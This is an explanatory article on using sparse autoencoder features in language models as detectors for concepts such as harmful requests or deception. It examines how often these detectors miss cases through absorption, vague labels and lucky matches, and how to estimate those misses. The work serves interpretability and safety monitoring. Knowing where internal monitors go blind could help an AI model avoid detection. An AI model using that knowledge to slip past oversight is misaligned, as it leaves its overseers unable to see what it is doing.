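# Sparse autoencoder features as detectors: how often they miss, and when an imperfect detector is still useful

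## Sparse autoencoders, features and the two ways a detector errs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity with a few active units out of thousands or millions, and many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or DNA sequences. Researchers developed the method to understand how models work, but a unit that responded to harmful requests or deception could also serve as a detector. A detector can err by firing when its target is absent (a false alarm) or by failing to fire when the target is present (a miss). With SAE units, misses have turned out to be much harder to see than false alarms, and how much they matter depends on what the detector is used for.

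### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of d numbers, called the layer's activations, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. The usual working hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Under this hypothesis, the further the point lies along the direction for Arabic text, the more strongly the model represents "Arabic text" at that token.

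Real models mostly do not have one neuron (one number in the list) per concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a small language model and found a single neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model can hold more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this in very small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Any further direction overlaps with some of the others, so a reading taken along it picks up traces of them.

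*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of a layer that represents three colours with only two numbers. Red, green and blue can each be assigned an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activations onto the red arrow then measures how much red is present. If only red is active, at strength 1, the red reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero removes this interference. If red and blue are both active, each at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. So the scheme works as long as few concepts are active at a time, and even then it shrinks some of the values it recovers. A detector that uses the red reading can therefore miss red when other colours are also active.

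It is not yet known how far this picture holds for large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what generalises from its simple networks to real ones, and later work has found concepts whose geometry is more complicated than a single line. Most work on SAEs still relies on the hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo the superposition. It takes the activations x of one layer at one token and first encodes them:

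f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b_dec from the activations, measures how far the result lies along each direction, and adds a bias b_enc. ReLU then sets every negative value to zero and leaves the positive ones alone. Where the bias is negative, it acts as a built-in threshold that the measurement has to clear. The entries of f are the SAE's latents, each of them either zero or positive on a given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents:

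x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each active latent adds its own direction, a column of W_dec, to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's value. The number of latents is the SAE's width, which is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues mostly used 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

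Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss as small as possible over a great many activations (8 billion of them in *Towards Monosemanticity*):

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ. Every active latent adds to this term, so training pushes the SAE to use few of them. Penalising L0, the number of active latents, would be preferable, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the sum is used instead. Gao and colleagues point out that, as a side effect, this penalty pushes all positive values towards zero, because it depends on their size as well as their number.

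Their alternative, TopK, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. This fixes the sparsity directly, but it is a drawback for detection because whether a latent fires now depends on the other latents' values. A latent with a fairly high value is still set to zero if k others are higher. For this reason *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), which used an SAE trained with k = 64, replaced TopK at detection time with JumpReLU, which compares each latent with a threshold independently of the others.

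No term in either loss refers to a concept, so training never penalises an SAE for leaving an Arabic latent at zero on half the Arabic text in the data, as long as the other latents reconstruct the activations well enough.

### Concept, latent and label

It is easy to speak of "the deception feature" as though it were one thing, when three things are involved. There is the concept in the world, which exists whether or not any model represents it. There is the latent, which is a direction, a bias and whatever pattern of firing results from them. And there is the label, a phrase that a person or another model wrote after looking at some of the texts on which the latent fires. A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a latent together with its label. (The literature is looser, and often uses "feature" for the latent alone or for the property of the text.)

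Base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, shows how the three can differ. In an SAE with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent that seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents. One fired mainly on the letters in base64 strings, another mainly on the digits, and the third on strings that encode readable text. Somebody who saw only the top examples for the letter latent could reasonably label it "base64", but that label would be too broad. Used as a base64 detector, the latent would miss the digits, even though it detects the letters well.

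Using a latent as a detector requires choosing a threshold and a unit to count in, such as tokens or whole texts. A latent produces one value per token, but users usually want a verdict on a whole text or request. A common solution is to flag the text if the latent's highest value across all tokens exceeds the threshold. Turner, Jermyn and Batson (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024) used the lowest possible threshold, counting a detection if the latent was active anywhere in a 128-token passage.

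The supervised alternative is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contains. A probe compares a weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b, with a threshold, much as a single row of an SAE's encoder does. To find the weights, researchers label examples with and without the concept, then fit w and b to tell them apart. They therefore choose the concept before training, whereas they name an SAE's features afterwards.

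Labelled data can also make it unclear which concept a probe has learned. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If all the negative examples are names of other people, the probe may learn to detect anything political; if they are random tokens, it may learn to detect people.

### Counting the errors

Take 10,000 texts, of which 100 contain the concept. The latent fires on 80 texts, and 70 of those alarms are right.

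| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent fires | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Latent silent | 30 | 9,890 | 9,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases where the detector fires, here 10 of 9,900, or about 0.1%. The base rate is the share of all cases where the concept is present, here 1%.

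Accuracy is of little use for rare concepts. This detector classifies 9,960 of 10,000 texts correctly (99.6%), but a detector that never fired would score 99%.

Precision and the false-positive rate are also easy to confuse, since both concern false alarms. They have different denominators, and only precision depends on the base rate. Suppose the same latent, with the same recall and false-positive rate, runs on 10,000 texts, 10 of which contain the concept. It catches 7 of them and still raises about 10 false alarms, so precision falls from 87.5% to roughly 41%.

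Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall as clues to what a unit represents. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit represents something narrower than the concept being tested, such as French nouns rather than French in general. High recall with low precision suggests that it represents something broader or responds to several unrelated things.

### The Arabic-script test

*Towards Monosemanticity* raised the question of misses early in SAE research. For a handful of latents, Bricken and colleagues set out to show that each had high "specificity" (when the latent is on, the concept is usually there) and high "sensitivity" (when the concept is there, the latent is usually on). Their sensitivity is recall, and their specificity is precision. In medicine, specificity instead means the share of healthy people who test negative. The detector in the table has a specificity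 of 99.9% in the medical sense and 87.5% in the paper's.

To measure either, they needed a way to tell which tokens were Arabic without relying on the latent. They scored each string s by log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)), which measures how much likelier the string is in Arabic script than in the data at large. By Bayes' rule this equals log(P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script)), which is simple to compute because Arabic script has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters. They set P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if every character in the string comes from those blocks, and to one in ten billion otherwise. (For tokens that hold only a fragment of a character, they looked at how often the fragment occurs in Arabic script.) Since a latent's response can depend on earlier tokens, they took the highest score over strings of various lengths ending at the token. Arabic script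 makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the score is close to a yes-or-no label, with a purely Arabic string scoring about +6.6 in natural logarithms and a string with a non-Arabic character about −16.

The latent had good precision, since 81% of the tokens on which it was active were Arabic script, about 600 times the base rate. Precision rose with activation strength, from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its value exceeded 5.

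The latent missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it stayed at zero on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Where the model's vocabulary splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the latent typically fired only on the second, and a different latent fired on the first. Bricken and colleagues gave no recall figure, but they reported a correlation of 0.74 between the latent and the score over 40 million tokens and called the latent "relatively sensitive".

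A correlation combines the two kinds of error, so it cannot show how common each one is. For two yes-or-no variables that are both rare, it is roughly the square root of the product of precision and recall. By that approximation, a correlation of 0.74 fits 81% precision with about 68% recall or 55% precision with perfect recall equally well. The published correlation also takes into account how strongly the latent responded, so even the 68% is only a rough guess.

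Other latents did better or worse, with 0.8 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for the base64 latent that prefers letters. Some of the shortfall came from the scoring rules. A measured miss is a disagreement between a detector and another test for the concept, and that test can be wrong. The base64 rule also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE had a separate latent. When the DNA latent disagreed with its scoring rule, the latent was nearly always right, since even a space between two triplets could make the rule fail.

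Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked concepts with an easy test of this kind. They say a simple rule would be hard to write for something like text about fantasy games, and it would be harder still for harmful requests or deception. They also, reasonably, cared more about precision, because they wanted to show that a latent, unlike a neuron, does not respond to unrelated things, and false alarms would be evidence against that. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved to a full-sized production model. They scored specificity and reported that sensitivity was more difficult to quantify.

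The usual way to study a latent, which is to collect texts that activate it and read them, has the same bias. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) observe in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that this method reveals what a feature does but not what it fails to do. In the example of the 10,000 texts, a person who reads all 80 texts on which the latent fires will find all 10 false alarms. The 30 misses are scattered among the 9,920 texts on which it doesn't fire, about one in every 330. Someone who carefully read 100 of those texts, chosen at random, would have about a three in four chance of finding no misses.

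## How a feature is labelled and tested

A person can label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires, but an SAE may have a million latents, so researchers use language models to write and grade the labels. Someone who wants a detector for harmful requests will pick a latent by its label and grade, and will expect it to catch whatever the label describes. If the label covers more than the latent responds to, the detector will miss some of those requests.

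### From activating texts to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a three-step process that several later projects have adopted. First, they ran a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. Some latents drop out at this step. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, about 15% never fired on the sample, and about 30% fired no more than 200 times. Latents for rare concepts are the most likely to fire this seldom, which is a problem for safety work.

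Second, they took 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which the latent fired, marked the tokens responsible, noted how strongly the latent fired, and asked a large language model to describe the pattern. One label, for example, was about prepositions and verbs of movement, often a return or reversal. Third, they gave the label to a language model and asked it to predict where the latent would fire in other texts.

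Labelling is cheap, at roughly $200 per million features by one estimate, but scoring the labels can cost much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of about $5 for labelling 540 features and $45 for scoring the labels.

The label depends heavily on which snippets the labelling model receives. Using only the strongest activations, Paulo and colleagues often got concise, specific labels that fitted those examples but missed much of the latent's other activity. Sampling evenly from weak to strong activations sometimes produced labels too broad to be meaningful. Weak activations are often noisy (only 25% of the Arabic latent's weakest activations were on Arabic script), so a label that covers them all may have to be vague.

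The strongest activations can also lead to a label that is too broad, as with the base64 latent that fired mainly on letters. Suppose a latent fires on requests for instructions to make illegal drugs and on no other harmful requests. The label "harmful requests" fits all 40 of its top snippets, and the snippets don't show that the latent fails to fire on requests for malware. Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write new texts that would activate a given latent. In preliminary experiments, adding the automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to labels that were "sometimes overly general and imprecise".

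One remedy is to also show the labelling model some texts on which the latent doesn't fire. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by how strongly the latent fires, adds a group on which it doesn't fire, and draws examples from every group. This should help most when the added group includes texts similar to those that make the latent fire. If the added documents are random, few will be harmful requests, and the examples still won't include the malware requests on which the drug latent doesn't fire.

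### What the scores reward

The oldest common scoring method is simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. A language model reads the label and a text and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real values. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to image models and uses a typical set-up. The labelling model sees five of the ten images that activate the latent most, and the predicting model sees the other five plus five random ones.

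A label can score well in simulation by separating very strong activations from unrelated material, even if it is not much use for anything in between. Paulo and colleagues note that favouring top examples biases the score, and that researchers accept this because simulation takes too much compute to run on hundreds of examples per feature.

Detection, an alternative that takes less compute, tests the label as a yes-or-no classifier of whether the latent fires anywhere in a given text. It takes little enough compute that texts with weak activations can be included. A label can score well on detection by identifying the right kind of text, even if it is wrong about which token matters. In fuzzing, the model is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens where the latent fires. A label that names the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing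 and worse on detection, so the two scores are more informative together.

As Paulo and colleagues say, the detection test measures both precision and recall, because it includes texts on which the latent does not fire. Both measure how well the label predicts the latent, whereas someone who uses the latent as a detector wants it to predict the concept. The label's precision in this test is the share of texts matching the label that make the latent fire, which is also the detector's recall.

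Detection is meant to expose misses, but it exposes few when the texts on which the latent doesn't fire are chosen at random. Suppose the drug latent is labelled "harmful requests", 1% of all texts are harmful requests, and the latent fires on a fifth of those. A typical test uses 50 texts on which the latent fires and 50 random texts on which it doesn't. A model that applies the label perfectly will get the first 50 right. The other 50 will contain an average of 0.4 harmful requests, which the model will get wrong. The label will therefore score 99.6% on average, even though the latent misses 80% of harmful requests.

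*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with formalising a "recall bias" in this kind of scoring and proposing counterexamples that test precision. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar test. Besides 50 random texts on which the latent is silent, it includes up to 50 on which the latent is silent but another with a similar decoder direction fires. If a neighbouring latent fires on malware requests, these would appear in the drug latent's test, and the label "harmful requests" would lose points for wrongly predicting that the drug latent fires on them. The added texts can't reveal such errors on requests where no neighbouring latent fires.

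The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the process at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the labelling model, or the wording of the label. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean all of it, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. When they changed only which examples were drawn from the same body of text, the value for detection scores was 0.18 with one language model and 0.07 with another, and the value for simulation scores was slightly below zero. Detection was still the most stable score overall, while fuzzing was unreliable under every kind of change.

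A stable average score can hide unstable rankings of individual features. One model's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. But under both detection and simulation scoring, the ten best features in one random draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. Anyone who picks the best-scoring "deception" latent from a list is therefore choosing largely by chance.

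### Safe-SAIL

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied automated labelling to safety. The team, from Alibaba and several universities, trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and published labels for 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

Weng and colleagues built 10,000 pairs of queries to find candidate latents. One query in each pair contains a safety-related concept, and the other is a language model's rewrite that removes the concept and keeps as much of the rest as possible. In one pair, a report of police shooting an armed attacker dead becomes a report of police injuring a man in an altercation. They kept a latent if its precision on such pairs was above 0.75 and its recall was above 0.2.

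The recall threshold is deliberately low because each feature was expected to represent a narrow part of a broader concept, and so to have high precision and low recall. A low threshold is sensible for mapping what a model represents, but it allows a feature to qualify while missing nearly 80% of the queries in its category.

The precision threshold is less strict than it looks, because half of the test queries contain the concept. A latent exactly at both thresholds fires on 20% of the queries with the concept and about 6.7% of the rewrites without it. If those rates held on data where 1% of texts contain the concept, precision would be about 3%. The latent should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary text, because the rewrites are deliberately close to the originals. Even so, a precision of 0.75 on this test can't be assumed in another setting.

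A large reasoning model then wrote the labels from examples at several activation levels. To score the labels by simulation, Weng and colleagues split each query into eight segments and asked a model which segments would activate the latent, instead of asking for a value on every token. This cut the text the model had to generate by about 55%, and the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with those from token-by-token simulation. They also checked the simulation methods against 200 features whose activations people had marked by hand.

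The scores depended strongly on which model wrote the labels:

| Labelling model | Average correlation | Share of labels above 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |

Weng and colleagues count a label as interpretable if it scores above 0.2, which is a generous standard for a detector. Even a correlation of 0.33 means that the simulated values account for only about 11% of the variation in the real ones. Most of these labels capture something true about their latents but leave much of the latents' firing pattern unexplained.

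In one case study, Weng and colleagues asked the model about the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and recorded three latents with labels about adult content. The latents generally tracked how confidently the model classified a site as pornographic. But they clearly missed onlyfans.com, where all three barely responded even though the model was highly confident. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on features they had not observed, or that it may only weakly associate the site with explicit content internally. In the first case, the information was in the model but not in the chosen latents.

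### Measuring sensitivity without a label

If a latent fails to fire on a text that matches its label, the latent may have missed the text or the label may be inaccurate. Tian and colleagues test the latent without using its label. They measure feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent fires on new texts similar to those that already activate it.

For each latent, a search of 2 million tokens of text supplied 15 activating examples: the 10 strongest and 5 more sampled with a preference for stronger activations. Each example consisted of the activating token with 10 tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini was shown all 15 and asked to write new texts that preserved whatever the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. Ten new texts were then run through the language model and its SAE. The sensitivity score is the fraction of these texts on which the latent fires, so a latent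 that fires on 7 of the 10 scores 0.7.

This only works if the new texts resemble the old ones, so Tian and colleagues had annotators check. The annotators compared 102 texts with examples that activate the relevant latent, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 102, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, 24 were real activating texts, and 16 were texts generated for some other latent. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of the real activating texts. With so few texts, that gap could easily be chance. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated", and gave none of the 16 texts written for other latents either of the two top ratings. As far as a human reader can tell, then, the failures were mostly real failures of the latents.

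The main test used an SAE with about a million latents from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. Most latents did well, but among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Eight never fired on any of the new texts generated for them, though in three of those cases the texts may be the cause, because they opened with the words that should have activated the latent, with no context before them. Sensitivity and interpretability scores had a correlation of only 0.24, so a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a latent fires reliably.

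Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in seven types of SAE on two language models, and in Gemma Scope the decline remained after Tian and colleagues corrected for how often the features fire. At a given width, SAEs with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity.

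These averages describe only the latents that passed two filters. Tian and colleagues dropped any latent with fewer than 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, and any that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its examples once the surrounding text was cut away. The second filter is justified because a latent that needs long context would fail on short generated texts simply because they are short. But together the filters removed 79% of the sampled latents in the million-wide SAE, and the 6% figure applies only to the 2,061 of 10,000 that remained. The removed latents include those for rare concepts and those that depend on more than a short stretch of text, and a detector for deception could well need both.

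The filter also raises the measured average sensitivity. Across 112 smaller SAEs, the average was 0.83 with all the sampled latents and 0.98 after Tian and colleagues excluded those that failed on shortened examples. Neither figure is clearly right, because the lower one includes failures that the shortening itself caused. The decline in sensitivity with width may also be steeper than it appears, because the filter removed about half of the latents at a width of 65,000 and about four-fifths at a million. However, Tian and colleagues found the same trend with other cutoffs.

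A latent can have a high sensitivity score and still have low recall for the concept in its label. The drug latent's 15 examples would all be requests about drugs, and so would the 10 new texts, so it could fire on all 10 and score 1.0 while missing 80% of harmful requests. The score is also imprecise with only 10 texts. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on all of them about one time in nine. A low score is more informative, because a latent that misses close copies of its own examples will be unreliable under any label.

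### Matches by luck

To find a detector for a concept, people often search all the latents for the one that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match by luck. Suppose there are 73,728 latents, each of which fires on a random half of all texts, and they are tested on 20 texts, 10 of which contain the concept. Each latent has about a 0.6% chance of classifying at least 16 of the 20 correctly, so around 436 latents would do so. The best of them would look excellent on these texts, but they would all do no better than chance on new ones.

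Testing the chosen latent on fresh texts exposes this kind of luck, but it doesn't expose a chance alignment with the concept. Even a random direction responds slightly to everything the model represents. Among thousands of random directions, a few will happen to line up fairly well with a given concept, and they will keep doing so on similar texts.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, along with versions in which they kept some parts at or near random values. In one version the decoder's directions stayed random, in another they could move only slightly from their random starting points, and in a third the encoder's directions stayed random. They then ran the standard tests on all the SAEs.

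A frozen version of the SAE averaged 0.87 on automated interpretability, scored by detection, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. For sparse probing, a simple classifier was trained on the single latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept. The frozen version reached an accuracy of 0.69 and the trained one 0.72, where guessing would give 0.50.

These headline figures come from versions in which the encoder still learns. For detection, the version with a random encoder is the fairer test of luck, because the encoder determines where a latent fires. That version did worse, reaching 0.64 against 0.72 with its best single latent in one comparison, and 0.73 against 0.85 with its best five. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs beat the frozen versions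 by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 single-latent comparisons.

Training does improve the detectors, but by less than the raw scores suggest. In that single-latent comparison, a random encoder achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and recommend training frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE. The same comparison would be useful for a single detector, because if the best latent from a random encoder does nearly as well on the same task, the chosen latent's score is weak evidence that it represents the concept.

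### Estimating the misses

None of these scores measures a detector's recall on the data where it will be used. Precision is fairly easy to measure there, but recall is harder because the misses are among the texts on which the latent is silent. In the earlier example of 10,000 texts, there are 30 misses among 9,920 silent texts. A reviewer who reads 530 of those at random will find one or two misses on average, and about one time in five will find none. Each miss found adds almost 19 to the estimated total, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a great deal.

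A test set in which the concept is common, like the query pairs in Safe-SAIL, avoids this problem because it contains many misses. However, recall measured on such a set applies only to the kinds of cases someone thought to collect. To measure recall on real data, a reviewer has to look for misses among the texts on which the latent did not fire. Stratified sampling makes this more efficient. The reviewer uses a second signal to sort those texts into groups, and reads a larger share of the groups where misses are more likely. The second signal could be a list of keywords, a linear probe, a language model's rating or a related latent. It can raise many false alarms, since it is used only to decide which texts to read.

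Suppose the second signal marks 920 of the 9,920 silent texts as suspicious, and that 28 of the 30 misses are among them, although the reviewer doesn't know this. The reviewer reads a quarter of the suspicious texts and 300 of the rest, which again makes 530. A typical result would be:

| Group | Texts | Read | Found with the concept | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent fires | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
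| Latent silent, second signal suspicious | 920 | 230 | 7 | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| Latent silent, second signal not suspicious | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 70 / (70 + 28 + 0), or 71%, close to the true 70%. For the same amount of reading, the reviewer has found seven examples that the latent misses, instead of one or two.

The zero in the last row needs care. When a random sample of n texts contains no misses, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate at about 3/n. For 300 texts that is 1%, so the 9,000 texts in the last group could contain as many as 90 misses. Recall would then be 70 / (70 + 28 + 90), or 37%. If the reviewer read 3,000 of the 9,000 and still found nothing, the limit would fall to about 9 misses, and recall would be at least 65%. (The 28 is uncertain too, because it rests on seven texts.)

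How much a reviewer should read depends on how much they trust the second signal to catch texts the latent misses. If a keyword list misses the same coded language as the latent, those texts will end up in the large group, where a small sample will probably miss them too.

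## Why features miss cases and fire on the wrong ones

A latent can miss a case for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Another latent may have learned part of the concept during training. The model may represent the concept in a way that no single latent can cover. Or the latent may have almost fired, but other latents were selected instead. Some misses happen consistently on the same kind of text, while others depend on the wording. False alarms have different causes, though a few overlap with the causes of misses.

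### Absorption

Every pig is a mammal, so a model that represents "pig" at some token will usually represent "mammal" there too. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, uses this pair to explain absorption. An SAE with one latent for each concept would activate both on a text about pigs. But if the pig latent's decoder direction also includes the mammal direction, the SAE can leave the mammal latent at zero and reconstruct the activation equally well with one fewer active latent. The mammal latent then activates only on mammals other than pigs, though it looks like a latent for all mammals.

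Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the phenomenon its name and proved that it lowers the training loss in a simple setting. Applied to the mammal example, the proof starts with two directions, m for mammal and p for pig, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. A text about some other mammal produces the activations m, a text about a pig produces m + p, and any other text produces zero. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much absorption there is:

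| | Mammal latent | Pig latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder direction | m − δp | p |
| Decoder direction | m | p + δm |

On a horse, the mammal latent has the value 1 and the pig latent 0, so the decoder returns m, which is correct. On a pig, the mammal latent has the value (m − δp)·(m + p) = 1 − δ, and the pig latent has the value 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)m + (p + δm) = m + p, so reconstruction is perfect at every level of absorption δ, and only the sparsity penalty varies with δ. The latents' values on a pig add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the mammal latent has the value 0 on pigs.

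Suppose 10% of tokens concern mammals and 20% of those concern pigs. The sum of the two latents' values averages 0.12 per token without absorption and 0.10 with it. Absorption lowers the mammal latent's recall from 100% to 80% but leaves its precision at 100%, so someone who reads the texts on which it fires will see nothing wrong.

The proof slightly overstates how much absorption reduces the penalty, because it lets the pig latent's decoder direction grow from length 1 to about 1.41 without increasing the penalty. Many SAEs prevent this. Templeton and colleagues, for example, multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction. With that correction, the total penalty on a pig is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). Absorption then reduces the penalty by less, but the total still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

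A lower loss doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution, so Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data. They built activations from four concepts, whose directions were perpendicular to one another in a 50-dimensional space. One concept was present in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The team then made the second concept appear only where the first did. The first concept's latent stopped firing whenever the second concept was present, and the second concept's latent took on the first concept's direction in addition to its own. The latents for the two unrelated concepts were unaffected.

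A similar experiment with a variant of TopK, which has no sparsity penalty, also produced absorption. When the number of active latents is fixed, representing a pig with one latent leaves room for another to represent something else, which improves the reconstruction.

Absorption can also be partial. In the experiment above, a concept was always present at strength 1 or absent. When the first concept's strength varied a little, its latent no longer fell silent every time. With the concepts renamed to match the mammal example, some of the results were:

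| Mammal strength | Pig strength | Mammal latent | Pig latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The pig latent supplies about 0.78 of the mammal direction whenever it fires, and the mammal latent adds the rest. A detector that reports a mammal when the mammal latent exceeds 0.5 would flag the first row and miss the other three.

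The hierarchy need not be strict for this to happen. When the second concept occurred 5% of the time without the first, the first concept's latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. This matters because few concepts in ordinary text are as strictly nested as pigs and mammals.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded its activations at the word being spelled. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. They repeated this across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE's letter latents matched the probes on F1, which combines precision and recall into a score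 between 0 and 1.

One latent looked like a reasonable detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on every S-word in a sample prompt except "short", where a different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe (1 would mean the same direction), about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

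To check whether the model relied on this contribution, the team then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S component from that latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was using the information that "short" begins with S, but a person watching the S latent would not have seen it.

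Chanin and colleagues built a measure from this case. A token counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, every main latent for the letter is inactive, and one other latent that points at least slightly towards the letter has a clearly larger effect than the rest. The absorption rate is the fraction of tokens correctly classified by the probe that are absorbed. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for two other small models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It also varied widely between letters, so a good result on one concept is little evidence of a good result on another.

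The measure is strict and probably undercounts absorption, because it excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so changing the original token no longer has much effect.

Karvonen and colleagues relaxed all three restrictions in *SAEBench*. They no longer test the effect on the model's answer. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, they add up how much of the letter's direction the main latents contribute (M) and how much other latents contribute (A). If the main latents supply less than the activations contain, the token's absorption score is

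A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's score is the average over tokens. In the second row of the table above, the pig latent contributes 0.78 of the mammal direction and the mammal latent 0.22, so the score is 0.78. The stricter measure would not count this case at all, because the mammal latent is still on.

The *SAEBench* score is harder for someone building a detector to interpret than a miss rate. An average of 0.1 could mean that the main latents don't fire on 10% of tokens, which would lower recall by a tenth. Or it could mean that they fire on every token at 90% of the proper strength, which wouldn't lower recall if the detector's threshold were low. The published settings also count any positive contribution from another latent, however small, so part of the score may come from ordinary overlap between directions.

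Both measures use first letters, where every label is certain. Neither shows how much absorption affects a concept such as deception, although the proof does not depend on the subject. It requires only a general concept, a more specific concept that implies it, and pressure to use few latents.

### Concepts in pieces

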